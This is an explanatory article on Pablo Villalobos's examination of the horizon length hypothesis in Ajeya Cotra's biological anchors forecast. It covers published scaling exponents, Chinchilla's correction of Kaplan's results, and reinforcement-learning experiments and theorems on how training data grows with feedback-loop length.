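# Villalobos's test of the horizon length hypothesis in the biological anchors forecast

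## What effective horizon length means in the biological anchors forecast

The horizon length hypothesis says that the computation needed to train an AI system rises in proportion to the length of the feedback loop in its task. Training a system that finds out how well it did after a year would therefore take far more computation than training one that finds out within a second. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built this idea into a 2020 report that forecasts when AI might transform the world. Pablo Villalobos of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, later examined it in a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*. He compared the hypothesis's predictions with measurements that other researchers had published, and ran no new experiments. His conclusion, which he calls weak, is that forecasters can't in practice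 use the hypothesis to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI. He argues that horizon lengths are hard to measure accurately, and that applying the hypothesis directly would overestimate the computation needed because it ignores savings from techniques such as curriculum learning (training on easier or shorter versions of a task before harder or longer ones).

### From a brain to a date

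Cotra released her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, in September 2020 through a LessWrong post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". She uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview with Daniel Filan for his podcast AXRP, she defined this as growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Her median date was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036, according to Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, where she moved the forecast earlier.

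She predicts the event indirectly, by estimating when somebody could afford the computation to train one model that would bring it about if copied and put to work everywhere. She measures computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer.

The estimate starts from the human brain, which has about 10^15 synapses. Each fires about once a second, and a firing does the work of perhaps one to ten FLOP, which gives a central figure of 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra told Filan that she then takes off about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) because a transformative model needn't do everything a brain does, and adds a couple because engineered things tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She ends up at 10^16 FLOP per second.

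The forecast converts that figure, which measures computation per second, into a network size. Size here means the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Networks do a roughly predictable amount of arithmetic per parameter each time they run, so 10^16 FLOP per second corresponds to between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters, with a median of about 3 × 10^14. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has about 10^11.

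Cotra uses scaling laws to estimate how much data a network of that size needs for training. When researchers train the same kind of network at many sizes, its performance follows smooth curves, usually power laws, which forecasters extend to sizes that nobody has trained. Cotra assumes that the number of data points grows as model size to the power α, with α at about 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data. In the *Two-year update* she says she based this figure heavily on measurements that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. For the brain-sized model, the median estimate is between 10 and 22 trillion data points.

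The last step converts the amount of computation required into a year. Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit, and that the price of computation, about one dollar per 10^17 FLOP in 2020, halves every two and a half years. She also assumes that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to about 1% of the largest country's annual output. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later reported that these growth rates were too low. The probability for a given year is the chance that the requirement has by then fallen below the amount of computation somebody would pay for.

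### What counts as one data point

All of this leaves open what counts as one of the trillions of data points. Cotra told Filan that her estimates span a very wide range because of this question, and that the answer is the second most important input to the forecast, after the brain's FLOP per second. For a language model, a data point can be a single word, which the model guesses and can immediately be checked on against the text. For a model that plays StarCraft, it can be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss. It can also be an hour's work on a college mathematics problem before checking the answer in the back of the book. At the longest extreme, it can be an animal's whole life, after which the only feedback is whether the animal reproduced.

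The longer horizons mostly come from reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to more reward. The reward may arrive long after the action that led to it.

Cotra's term for the quantity that varies here is effective horizon length. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reprints her definition, which comes to this: take a small change to the model, and ask how much data it needs on average before one can be confident, to some chosen degree, that the change helped or hurt. The definition fits how training works, since training is a long series of small changes and each of them needs evidence in its favour. Cotra lists several things that can make the evidence slow to accumulate:

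- True measures of success may be sparse, and the stand-ins that fill the gaps may be noisy or biased.
- The consequences of a single action may take a long time to play out.
- Those consequences may depend heavily on luck.
- Some inputs may be very rare and yet matter a great deal, as emergencies do for a pilot.

This definition is broader than the everyday idea of a feedback loop, and broader than the way Cotra sometimes explains it. In the interview with Filan, she separates horizon from ordinary noise. If a model is learning to label photographs but a coin flip decides each time whether it is told if it was right, it will need more photographs, but it can process them all in parallel. Making coffee is the opposite case, because the steps have to happen in order but the feedback at the end is perfectly clear. Cotra was willing to assume that the scaling laws she extrapolated already included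 a typical amount of noise, but not that they included a typical horizon, because horizons were visibly growing. Agents that played Atari games in 2015 took account of rewards about seven seconds ahead, while those that played Dota and StarCraft by 2020 looked five to ten minutes ahead.

Those last figures are explicit horizons. An explicit horizon is the number of steps over which a learning algorithm counts later rewards, and the discount rate sets it. The effective horizon also depends on luck, sparse signals and rare inputs, so it has to be estimated. The time horizon used by the evaluation group METR has a similar name but describes models after training. METR (2026) explains it as an amount of human labour, not as how long an AI can work alone.

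### Why the unit is a subjective second

Cotra defines the effective horizon length in terms of an amount of data but measures it in subjective seconds. This confused at least one careful reader of the draft, who asked on LessWrong what the units were. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human takes in during one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. On fast chips, that may be a thousandth of a second of clock time.

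The conversion is needed because the forecast starts from a brain. Cotra's 10^16 FLOP is the compute needed for one second of brain-like experience, so to find the compute needed for a data point, she has to know how many such seconds it contains. Clock time would not work, because a faster computer would appear to shorten the task. The same reader pointed out that the conversion assumes there is a human rate of taking in data to compare the model with. That rate is easy to find for text but much less obvious for a robot or a trading system.

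With the units settled, the cost of training is a product:

training compute = F · H · K · P^α

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Value in Cotra's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | computation the model does per subjective second | FLOP per subjective second | about 10^16 |
| H | effective horizon length | subjective seconds per data point | 1 to 10^9 |
| K | constant that sets the overall level of the data requirement | data points | fitted together with α |
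| P | model size | parameters | about 3 × 10^14 |
| α | data exponent | none | about 0.8 |

K · P^α is the number of data points. Multiplying it by H gives subjective seconds of experience, and multiplying that by F gives FLOP.

### What the horizon does to the bill

H is outside the power law and multiplies the rest of the formula. Villalobos estimates that H can vary between tasks by up to eight orders of magnitude, comparing balancing a pole on one's hand, which has a feedback loop of less than a second, with running a company, which has loops of months or years. The arithmetic supports this, since a year is about a hundred million times as long as a third of a second.

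Multiplying the medians for F and for the number of data points gives roughly 10^29 FLOP for each second of horizon. Cotra's figure is nearer to 10^30, probably because she combined whole probability distributions rather than just their medians. Training a brain-sized model therefore takes about H × 10^30 FLOP. A one-second horizon requires 10^30 FLOP, which would cost around ten trillion dollars at 2020 prices. A one-day horizon (86,400 seconds) requires nearly 10^35 FLOP, and a three-year horizon about 10^38. The model size and the number of data points are the same in all three cases. Cotra estimated that the largest training run in a published paper at the time, for DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP.

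Cotra split the possible values of H into three ranges and weighted each by how likely it was to be the route to a transformative model that takes the least compute.

| Path | Horizon in subjective seconds | In everyday units | Weight | Median training compute, 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10^3 | one second to 17 minutes | 20% | about 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 10^3 to 10^6 | 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | about 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
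| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 | 12 days to 32 years | 15% | about 10^38 FLOP |

The medians agree with the rule of thumb to within a factor of about three. Cotra spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude within each range, so the midpoints are about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. Multiplying these by 10^30 gives 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a widely read summary of the report, gives lower figures of 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, which correspond to the bottom of each range.

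Cotra splits the other 35% of the weight four ways. She gives 5% to the computation a brain performs while growing up, 10% to the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history, 10% to a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and 10% to the possibility that all of these estimates are too low. Horizon length also matters for the genome estimate, because Cotra assumes a horizon of one to 32 years for it.

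Dividing the weight among the three ranges is a matter of judgement that depends on how much of a long task a model can learn from short ones. Astral Codex Ten uses the example of writing a book. The horizon is short if good books are mostly good sentences strung together, because a model can then learn from feedback on sentences. It is long if a model can learn the skill only by writing a whole book and having it judged. Cotra treats the long path as a conservative default, in which developers train directly on a task where each data point takes about a subjective year, and she expects researchers to find a method that needs less compute. H therefore depends on the training method as much as on the job, and someone who sets H to several years because running a company takes years will probably overestimate the compute needed.

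### Two claims inside the hypothesis

F is roughly proportional to model size, because each parameter adds arithmetic. In Cotra's formula, training compute therefore grows as H times P to the power 1 + α. Villalobos states the hypothesis in this form, as horizon length times a power of model size, and adds that the exponent is the same for all tasks.

One assumption is that **a single data exponent holds for every task**. Without it, no fixed multiplier could relate the data requirements of different tasks. Suppose the exponent were 0.7 for predicting text and 0.9 for playing a game. The ratio of the game's data requirement to the text's would then grow as P^0.2, where P is the number of parameters, so it would be ten times larger at 10^14 parameters than at 10^9. A researcher who measured the ratio on small models would get the wrong answer for a brain-sized one.

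The other claim is that **the multiplier grows in proportion to the horizon**. Cotra wrote that, at first glance, she would expect doubling the effective horizon to double the training data. This is nearly true by her own definition. If each small change takes twice as much data to evaluate, and training needs the same number of changes, the total doubles. The claim becomes a testable prediction once somebody estimates H from something observable, such as the length of a game or the discount rate.

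An early reader of the draft asked where the proportionality came from and suggested that the relation might as easily be logarithmic or exponential. Cotra agreed that the uncertainty about its form was important, and said it had led her to put more weight on the short path and on the possibility that all her estimates were too low. She still predicted proportionality in clean artificial cases. For example, if someone inserted a blank screen between every two frames of an Atari game, she expected the training computation to double.

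Either claim could be false while the other is true. If every task shared one exponent but the multiplier rose much more slowly than the horizon, the formula would keep the same form, but the medium and long paths, now three and a half and seven orders of magnitude above the short one, would be much closer to it.

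## How Villalobos checked the hypothesis against published scaling exponents

Villalobos posted his check on 6 April 2023, ten weeks after releasing a database of scaling laws. He had built the database by going through dozens of papers published since 2015 and tabulating the curves they reported (*Scaling laws literature review*, 2023). The horizon length hypothesis requires every task to have the same data exponent, α, so comparing published exponents is an easy way to test it. If the published exponents differ, either the hypothesis is wrong or some of the measurements are.

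The published scaling exponents differ a lot. A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* read Villalobos's graph of them as allowing anything from about 0.3 to 1.6.

### Deriving the exponent

Papers on scaling often report other quantities, from which a reader has to work out α. Many of them fit a curve for the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts:

L = A·P^−a + B·D^−b

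Here P is the number of parameters, D is the number of data points, and A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their results. The first term is the error due to the model being too small, and the second is the error due to too little data. There is usually also a fixed amount of error that no model can remove.

Training compute is roughly proportional to P times D, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets less data. The compute-optimal split, the one with the lowest loss for the budget, is the point where shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps. Setting the derivative to zero gives a·A·P^−a = b·B·D^−b, and rearranging gives

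D = (bB/aA)^(1/b) · P^(a/b)

So α is a/b. If error falls equally fast with size and with data, α is 1, and size and data should grow in proportion. If error falls more slowly with size than with data, α is below 1, and most of a growing budget should go into larger models.

Other researchers find the best model size for each compute budget directly. If the best size grows as compute to the power s, the data grows as compute to the power 1 − s, so α = (1 − s)/s.

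Villalobos's argument relies on three papers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained text-predicting networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to images, video and computer-generated mathematics problems. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind measured scaling on text again with over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), then trained a large model, Chinchilla, to confirm the result.

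| Task | Measured by | s | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | Henighan and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | Henighan and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Video | Henighan and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics problems | Henighan and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Text | Hoffmann and colleagues, three methods | 0.46 to 0.50 | 1.0 to 1.17 |

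The two exponents measured for text differ much more than those of any two tasks that Henighan and colleagues measured. To their surprise, they found s close to 0.7 for every task. This favours the hypothesis in one respect, since tasks measured in the same way gave roughly the same exponent. It also suggests that much of the scatter in the literature comes from how researchers measure rather than from the tasks.

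### Why Chinchilla corrected the earlier result

For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than Gopher on nearly every task, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60% on a broad set of exam-like questions.

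They trace the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment training makes at each step. Researchers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how much data they wanted to study. A result taken partway through a long schedule is worse than the result of a short run with a schedule of the right length. The distortion is greatest at small budgets, where runs stop earliest. It makes extra data look too valuable there, so the estimated best model for a small budget is too small, and the best model size appears to grow too steeply with budget.

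Model size also played a part. Many of the earlier runs used networks with fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs used more than 500 million. The curve of best model size against compute bends slightly downwards, so a straight line fitted to small models overestimates the best size for large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that even their own line might overestimate it, which would put the true α for very large models a little above 1.

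### Where Cotra's 0.8 came from

Cotra relied on Kaplan and colleagues but used an exponent of 0.8, more than twice their compute-optimal value. Their paper has a separate rule for how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of its training examples and doing worse on new ones. That amount grows with model size P as P^0.74, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the data. The exponent 0.74 is the ratio a/b from a joint fit to size and data. When Kaplan and colleagues fitted a and b separately, they got 0.076 and 0.095, which give a ratio of 0.8.

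Kaplan and colleagues warned that following this rule isn't usually the most efficient use of compute. They derived the efficient split from a different equation, in which the number of training steps limits the loss instead of the amount of data. But they also found that data grows so slowly under the efficient rule that, at around 10^12 parameters, a model should start to overfit even if it never sees the same text twice. They expected their laws to break down by that size. Cotra's brain-sized model is about 300 times larger, so the overfitting rule was a defensible choice for it. The exponent of 0.8 also turned out to be much closer to Chinchilla's value than 0.37 was.

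The rules are easy to mix up. For example, *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, presents the 0.74 rule as Kaplan and colleagues' method for dividing a compute budget.

### Theory against measurement

Villalobos thinks α is probably 1. He starts from bounds in statistical learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs. These bounds suggest that data should grow in proportion to model size, which is known to hold for perceptrons (networks with a single layer). For some other simple cases, a and b are both 1/2, so their ratio is also 1.

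Villalobos calls this evidence weakly positive, which seems about right. As he notes, researchers dispute whether classical learning theory applies to deep networks at all, and some theoretical analyses give other answers. His literature review adds that earlier theories often predicted a b of 1 or 1/2, while measured values are usually below 1/2. This doesn't rule out α = 1, because only the ratio a/b matters. In the theories he found most convincing, the exponents are inversely proportional to the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. If this holds for both a and b, with the same constants in every task, the dimension cancels out of a/b and all tasks have the same exponent.

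Still, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no existing theory could quantitatively predict the exponents for any modern language model. They offer the first that can, but only for the case where data is the bottleneck. It predicts b but not a, so it doesn't settle the ratio.

Villalobos does not think the scatter in the published exponents refutes the hypothesis. He argues that the measurements are noisy, and that the OpenAI experiments on images and video are suspect because the same approach gave wrong results for text. Chinchilla, the most careful measurement at scale, gave an exponent of 1. Villalobos concludes that the empirical evidence is inconclusive, and in the comments he puts a probability of more than 50% on α = 1.

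The suspicion about the image and video results is reasonable. Henighan and colleagues say they left out a correction for batch size (how many examples the model processes between adjustments) because it would have taken many more experiments. They were still confident that data should grow no faster than P^(2/3) for any kind of data, but Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that for text 17 months later. This is a reason to distrust the value of 0.54 for images, but it isn't evidence that the true value is 1. Chinchilla concerns text, and when Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on another collection of web text and a collection of computer code, they found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion for both. This is some evidence for a common exponent, but only across tasks that resemble each other closely.

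### How fragile the fits are

Later work has mostly supported equal scaling for text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) report that other teams have replicated it, although one found that the best ratio of data to parameters falls with higher-quality data. But Besiroglu's team couldn't reproduce one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three fits from the published description.

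Li and colleagues found this kind of trouble throughout the literature. Of the 51 papers they surveyed, 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 provided code for the analysis. Only 13 trained any model with more than two billion parameters. They then refitted scaling laws to three sets of training runs, changing one decision at a time:

- Using one learning rate for all model sizes, instead of tuning it for each, changed the results dramatically.
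- Leaving out the largest models shifted the predicted best ratio of data to parameters by a large amount.
- When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit put the best ratio below 18 at large budgets. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it put the best ratio above 22.
- On data reconstructed from Hoffmann and colleagues' own paper, starting the fitting procedure from the published answer returned nearly the same answer. A search from 4,500 starting points found a different curve that fitted better.

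The third result is the most worrying for anyone comparing exponents across papers, because the optimum a team found depended partly on the range of runs it chose. Villalobos raised the same concern in 2023 with much less evidence. He argued that if leading laboratories got these exponents wrong, they must be hard to measure, and forecasts shouldn't rely on them.

### From the exponent to the horizon

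The hypothesis also claims that the horizon multiplier, the factor by which one task needs more data than another at the same model size, grows with the horizon. Comparing exponents doesn't test this. In every task in the table, the model predicts the next small piece of a sequence and the prediction is scored immediately, so the horizon barely varies. The commenter who had read the graph as allowing 0.3 to 1.6 asked Villalobos what any of this had to do with horizon length.

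The objection is fair, but a small error in the exponent can produce a large error in the multiplier. Suppose two teams study the same task and agree exactly about how much data a model with 10^8 parameters needs, but their exponents differ by 0.2. The multipliers in their power laws must then differ by a factor of (10^8)^0.2, which is about 40.

Text prediction provides a worse case. For a model with P parameters, Kaplan and colleagues' compute-optimal fit gives about 8 million × P^0.37 tokens, and Chinchilla's gives about 20 × P. The two nearly agree at 1.3 billion parameters, giving 20 and 26 billion tokens, but their multipliers differ by a factor of about 400,000. Inferring horizon length from the multipliers would therefore suggest a difference of more than five orders of magnitude, even though both fits describe the same task with the same horizon.

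Comparing two tasks at a fixed model size avoids the worst of this, but the result still needn't reflect the horizon. Henighan and colleagues' fits imply that a billion-parameter model should train on about 10 billion tokens of text, or about 160 billion tokens of 32×32 images, where each token is one colour value of one pixel. The multiplier is 16, even though both tasks give equally immediate feedback. Some of it may come from the batch-size correction, which only the text measurements included. The rest presumably reflects how much a model can learn from a pixel compared with a word.

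### Measuring the multiplier or guessing it

Villalobos replies in the comments that even if α is exactly 1 for every task, a forecaster still needs the multiplier for the task that matters. He sees two ways to get it.

One option is to fit scaling laws for that task. This takes a lot of experimentation, including choosing a training method and tuning carefully, and he thinks only a handful of organisations could do it accurately. They could do it only for training methods that already exist, which is a problem for a forecast about systems decades away.

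The derivation above shows that the measurement must be precise. When a and b are equal, the number of data points per parameter is (B/A)^(1/b). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an example in which both exponents are 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A, which yields Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Because 1/0.35 is nearly 3, a 10% error in B/A changes this ratio by about 30%, and a factor-of-two error changes it sevenfold. Errors of this size are tolerable when the candidate horizons span nine orders of magnitude. But it is hard to get a fit that good for a task like running a company, because nobody can repeat the task thousands of times at different model sizes.

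The other way is to estimate the length of a task's feedback loops by reasoning about the task. Villalobos expects this to give estimates that are too high. Someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback within hours or days, from a bad meeting or a customer complaint, long before the annual results. A proper estimate would break the job into pieces like these and weight each by its importance, which he says nobody knows how to do.

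Villalobos advises keeping Cotra's broad spread over short, medium and long horizons, and not spending effort refining it. If anything, he would lean towards short horizons, because researchers have so far had a lot of success turning long tasks into short learning problems. One of his examples is pretraining, in which a language model learns by predicting the next word. Another is expert iteration, in which a model searches for good moves or answers and then trains to produce them directly.

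### Training that mixes horizons

That success also leads to his other practical objection. The hypothesis assigns one horizon to each task, as if a model learned the task directly and from scratch. In practice, developers use curriculum learning and transfer learning (training a model on a different task first). Both can move most of the training onto short-horizon tasks and leave a small amount for the long-horizon one. In that case, multiplying the whole data requirement by the long horizon overestimates the compute.

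To repair the hypothesis, Villalobos suggests splitting training into phases, or into several kinds of reward, each with its own horizon, and applying the hypothesis to each part separately. For example, a language model's pretraining has a horizon of one token, while the later phase, in which it learns from human ratings of whole answers, arguably has a longer one. He hadn't tested this idea, but he would do so by training on a concrete task with several methods, or with mixtures of rewards that arrive after different delays.

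Suppose that, under this repair, 99% of the data points have a one-second horizon and 1% have a one-day horizon (86,400 seconds). The average horizon is then about 865 seconds, so training takes about a hundredth of the compute it would if every data point had a one-day horizon. If only 0.1% have a one-day horizon, it takes about a thousandth. The long-horizon phase still accounts for nearly all of the compute, so the total depends almost entirely on how small that phase can be.

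The hypothesis gives no way to calculate that share, which depends on how much of the long task a model has already learned from the short ones. In his literature review, Villalobos had looked for a law that predicts this kind of transfer, but he found no simple one that covers arbitrary tasks. He found that performance on one task predicts performance on a second reasonably well when the two are similar, but when they are very different, the result depends heavily on the network's design and training settings.

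## Whether longer horizons need proportionally more training data

To find out whether the data requirement grows in proportion to the horizon, researchers have to change a task's horizon and keep everything else the same, because published exponents can't show it. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) ran such an experiment at OpenAI in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. In their toy task, the data requirement was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Later experiments on harder tasks gave messier results because training on long horizons often failed outright.

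### Why a longer horizon makes learning noisier

Much of reinforcement learning uses policy gradients. The algorithm adds up the rewards that follow each action and makes the action more likely if the total was better than expected. But the total also includes rewards that the action didn't cause. Suppose a model answers 100 unrelated quiz questions, and the algorithm credits each answer with the points for that question and every later one. The first answer is then credited with the points from all 100 questions. The adjustment is still right on average, because the unrelated points are as likely to be above expectation as below it, but any single adjustment is mostly noise.

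The variances of independent quantities add, so crediting an action with h unrelated rewards adds variance in proportion to h. Averaging over a batch of samples divides the variance by the size of the batch. With ten times the variance, a model therefore needs ten times the samples to learn equally well. This is the basic argument that training data must grow in proportion to horizon length. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) contains a version of it, in which the variance grows nearly linearly with the length of an episode (one complete attempt at the task). Discounting later rewards reduces the variance, but it biases learning if actions have long-lasting effects.

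The growth also depends on the algorithm. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs that variance grows polynomially with episode length for an early method, REINFORCE, but doesn't depend on episode length for a refinement that ignores rewards from before the action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how algorithms assign credit, adds that the variance depends on how a model's actions correlate and on the baseline used to judge whether a result is better than expected, so no universal multiplier follows from the horizon alone.

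### A task with an adjustable horizon

Hilton and colleagues trained models of many sizes in three settings. The first was Procgen, a set of simple video games, from which they used CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot in easy and hard modes. The second was a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. The third was a toy task using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

Game scores don't rise smoothly with training. In StarPilot, a score of 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but a score of 20 takes little more skill. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured performance as the least compute that a model of any size needs to reach a given score. On this measure, the results followed the same kind of power law as text prediction. The table gives the exponent s with which the best model size grows with compute, and the data exponent α that follows from it.

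| Setting | Interactions per training run | s | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | 200 million | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Dota 2 | 14 to 83 billion | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| MNIST | 34 million | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.5 |

In the MNIST task, the model labels a random digit at each step and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its answers don't affect later digits or rewards, so the natural horizon is one step. Hilton and colleagues lengthened the horizon artificially by making the algorithm also credit each answer with later rewards, without changing the digits or the rewards themselves. A reward k steps later is weighted by γ^k, where γ is the discount rate. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) and varied the explicit horizon h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is 0, so each answer gets credit only for its own reward, and γ rises to about 0.992 at h = 256.

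They predicted that the variance of the gradient would be approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

The matrices Σ and Π don't depend on h. Σ is the noise inherent in the task, and Π sets the scale of the noise from crediting answers with unrelated rewards. The bracket comes from adding up the noise of all the later rewards. A reward with weight γ^k contributes variance in proportion to γ^(2k), and the sum γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … equals γ²/(1 − γ²). In terms of h, this is (h + 1/h − 2)/4, and the factor of 1/4 is included in Π. The bracket is zero at h = 1 and close to h when h is large.

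Since a larger batch can offset extra variance, the number of samples needed should be a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon length h. Hilton and colleagues checked this by counting how many digits a model had to see before it labelled 99% correctly. Plotted against h, the counts lay close to a straight line, though the fit was worse for larger models and short horizons. At the shortest horizons the count fell as h rose, which they suspect was due to poorly chosen training settings.

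If part of the data requirement is fixed, the total grows much more slowly than the horizon at moderate horizons. Suppose the fixed part is 100 times the amount added by each step of horizon. Training then takes 101 units of data at h = 1 and 356 units at h = 256, which is about 3.5 times as much data for a horizon 256 times as long. At long horizons the fixed part makes little difference, and going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 multiplies the requirement by 9.9.

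The ratio of 100 is realistic for this task. According to the curves that Hilton and colleagues fitted, raising h from 1 to 256 multiplies the compute-optimal training compute by about 2.5 for a model with 100,000 parameters and by about 5 for one with a million.

### From the explicit horizon to the effective one

Cotra defines the effective horizon so that the data requirement is roughly proportional to it. An experiment that varies the explicit horizon h therefore can't refute that proportionality, but it can show how the effective horizon depends on h. In the example above, making h 256 times longer makes the effective horizon only 3.5 times longer. Someone who measured the data requirement on a one-step task and multiplied it by h would overestimate the data needed for very long horizons by a factor of about 100.

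The experiment didn't vary other causes of a long effective horizon, such as sparse rewards. In the MNIST task, every step brings a reward and the steps are independent, so the model never has to discover a rare sequence of actions that earns a reward. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the effective horizon depends on how far rewards lag behind the actions the model is currently learning, and that the discount rate sets only an upper limit. The effective horizon might then lengthen during training, as the model moves from skills with quick feedback to skills with slow feedback. A single horizon length for the whole task would not capture this, and the exponent could change as well as the multiplier.

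Hilton and colleagues' comparison between tasks suggests that multipliers in reinforcement learning can be very large. MNIST at h = 1 and Dota 2 have similar exponents, but a model of the same size needs to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to be compute-optimal. They consider horizon length a plausible cause, but the tasks also differ in what there is to learn and in the type of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of horizon length.

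The exponents are less reliable. Hilton and colleagues took snapshots from single long runs instead of giving each compute budget its own learning-rate schedule, a shortcut that Chinchilla had shown to distort exponents for text. The exponent s appears to fall from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, which would contradict the claim of a common exponent, but they think the values at long horizons are probably too low because their larger models hadn't trained long enough there. They also think careful measurement might give about 0.5 in every domain, but call their evidence inconclusive.

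When readers asked whether the paper should raise or lower forecasts of long-horizon training requirements, Hilton answered that it depended on what they had expected. Anyone who had assumed that requirements grow in strict proportion to horizon length should lower their estimate, because part of the requirement is fixed, but sparse rewards could raise it again. The results also support estimating training compute from the size of a brain-like network, since reinforcement learning seems to follow power laws with multipliers that vary a lot. Giving that method more weight could raise or lower a forecast, depending on the results of the forecaster's other methods.

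### Theorems in which the horizon hardly matters

Theorists have studied a cleaner version of the question, in problems small enough to list every situation and action in a table. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed to learn such a problem must grow linearly with the length of an episode. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, refuted this with an algorithm whose requirement grows only with powers of the logarithm of the length. Their algorithm takes exponential time to run, but Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found an efficient one. Leaving out logarithms, it needs about

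SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes, where S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible score. When ε is small, the first term dominates, and it matches what a problem with only one step requires.

Most of the apparent conflict with the noise argument comes from the units. The theorems are stated in episodes, and an episode of length H contains H steps. If the number of episodes barely changes with H, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to H, and so does the compute used by a model that runs once per step. In Cotra's formula, an episode corresponds to a data point, and H already multiplies the compute per data point. The theorems therefore fit the proportional claim quite well. If Jiang and Agarwal had been right, the number of steps would have grown as the square of the horizon.

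The result also depends on the rules staying the same at every step. Zhang and colleagues note that if the rules change from step to step, the bound on accumulated losses grows by a factor of √H, which means H times as many episodes. The formula also grows with S, and longer real-world tasks usually involve more situations. For both reasons, it is risky to apply these theorems to something like running a company.

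### When more data does not help

The noise argument assumes that a model can overcome a long horizon with enough data. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on four difficult simulated robot tasks, including moving eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The models learned from recordings of earlier behaviour, so they didn't have to explore. The largest datasets had a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount.

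None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data increased. Models up to 35 times larger did better on some tasks but still didn't master them. The recordings probably didn't cause the failures, because the same methods solved versions with fewer objects from data gathered in the same way.

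Park and colleagues looked for the cause in an artificial combination lock with H positions, each with one correct action out of two. A wrong action sends the model back to the start. They varied H from 256 to 4,096 and compared two forms of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward from each position partly from its own estimates for later positions. One form looked ahead one step and the other looked ahead 64. As H increased, the one-step form's performance fell faster. The one-step form's errors also grew with distance from the goal, because errors in each estimate carried over into the estimate for the position before it.

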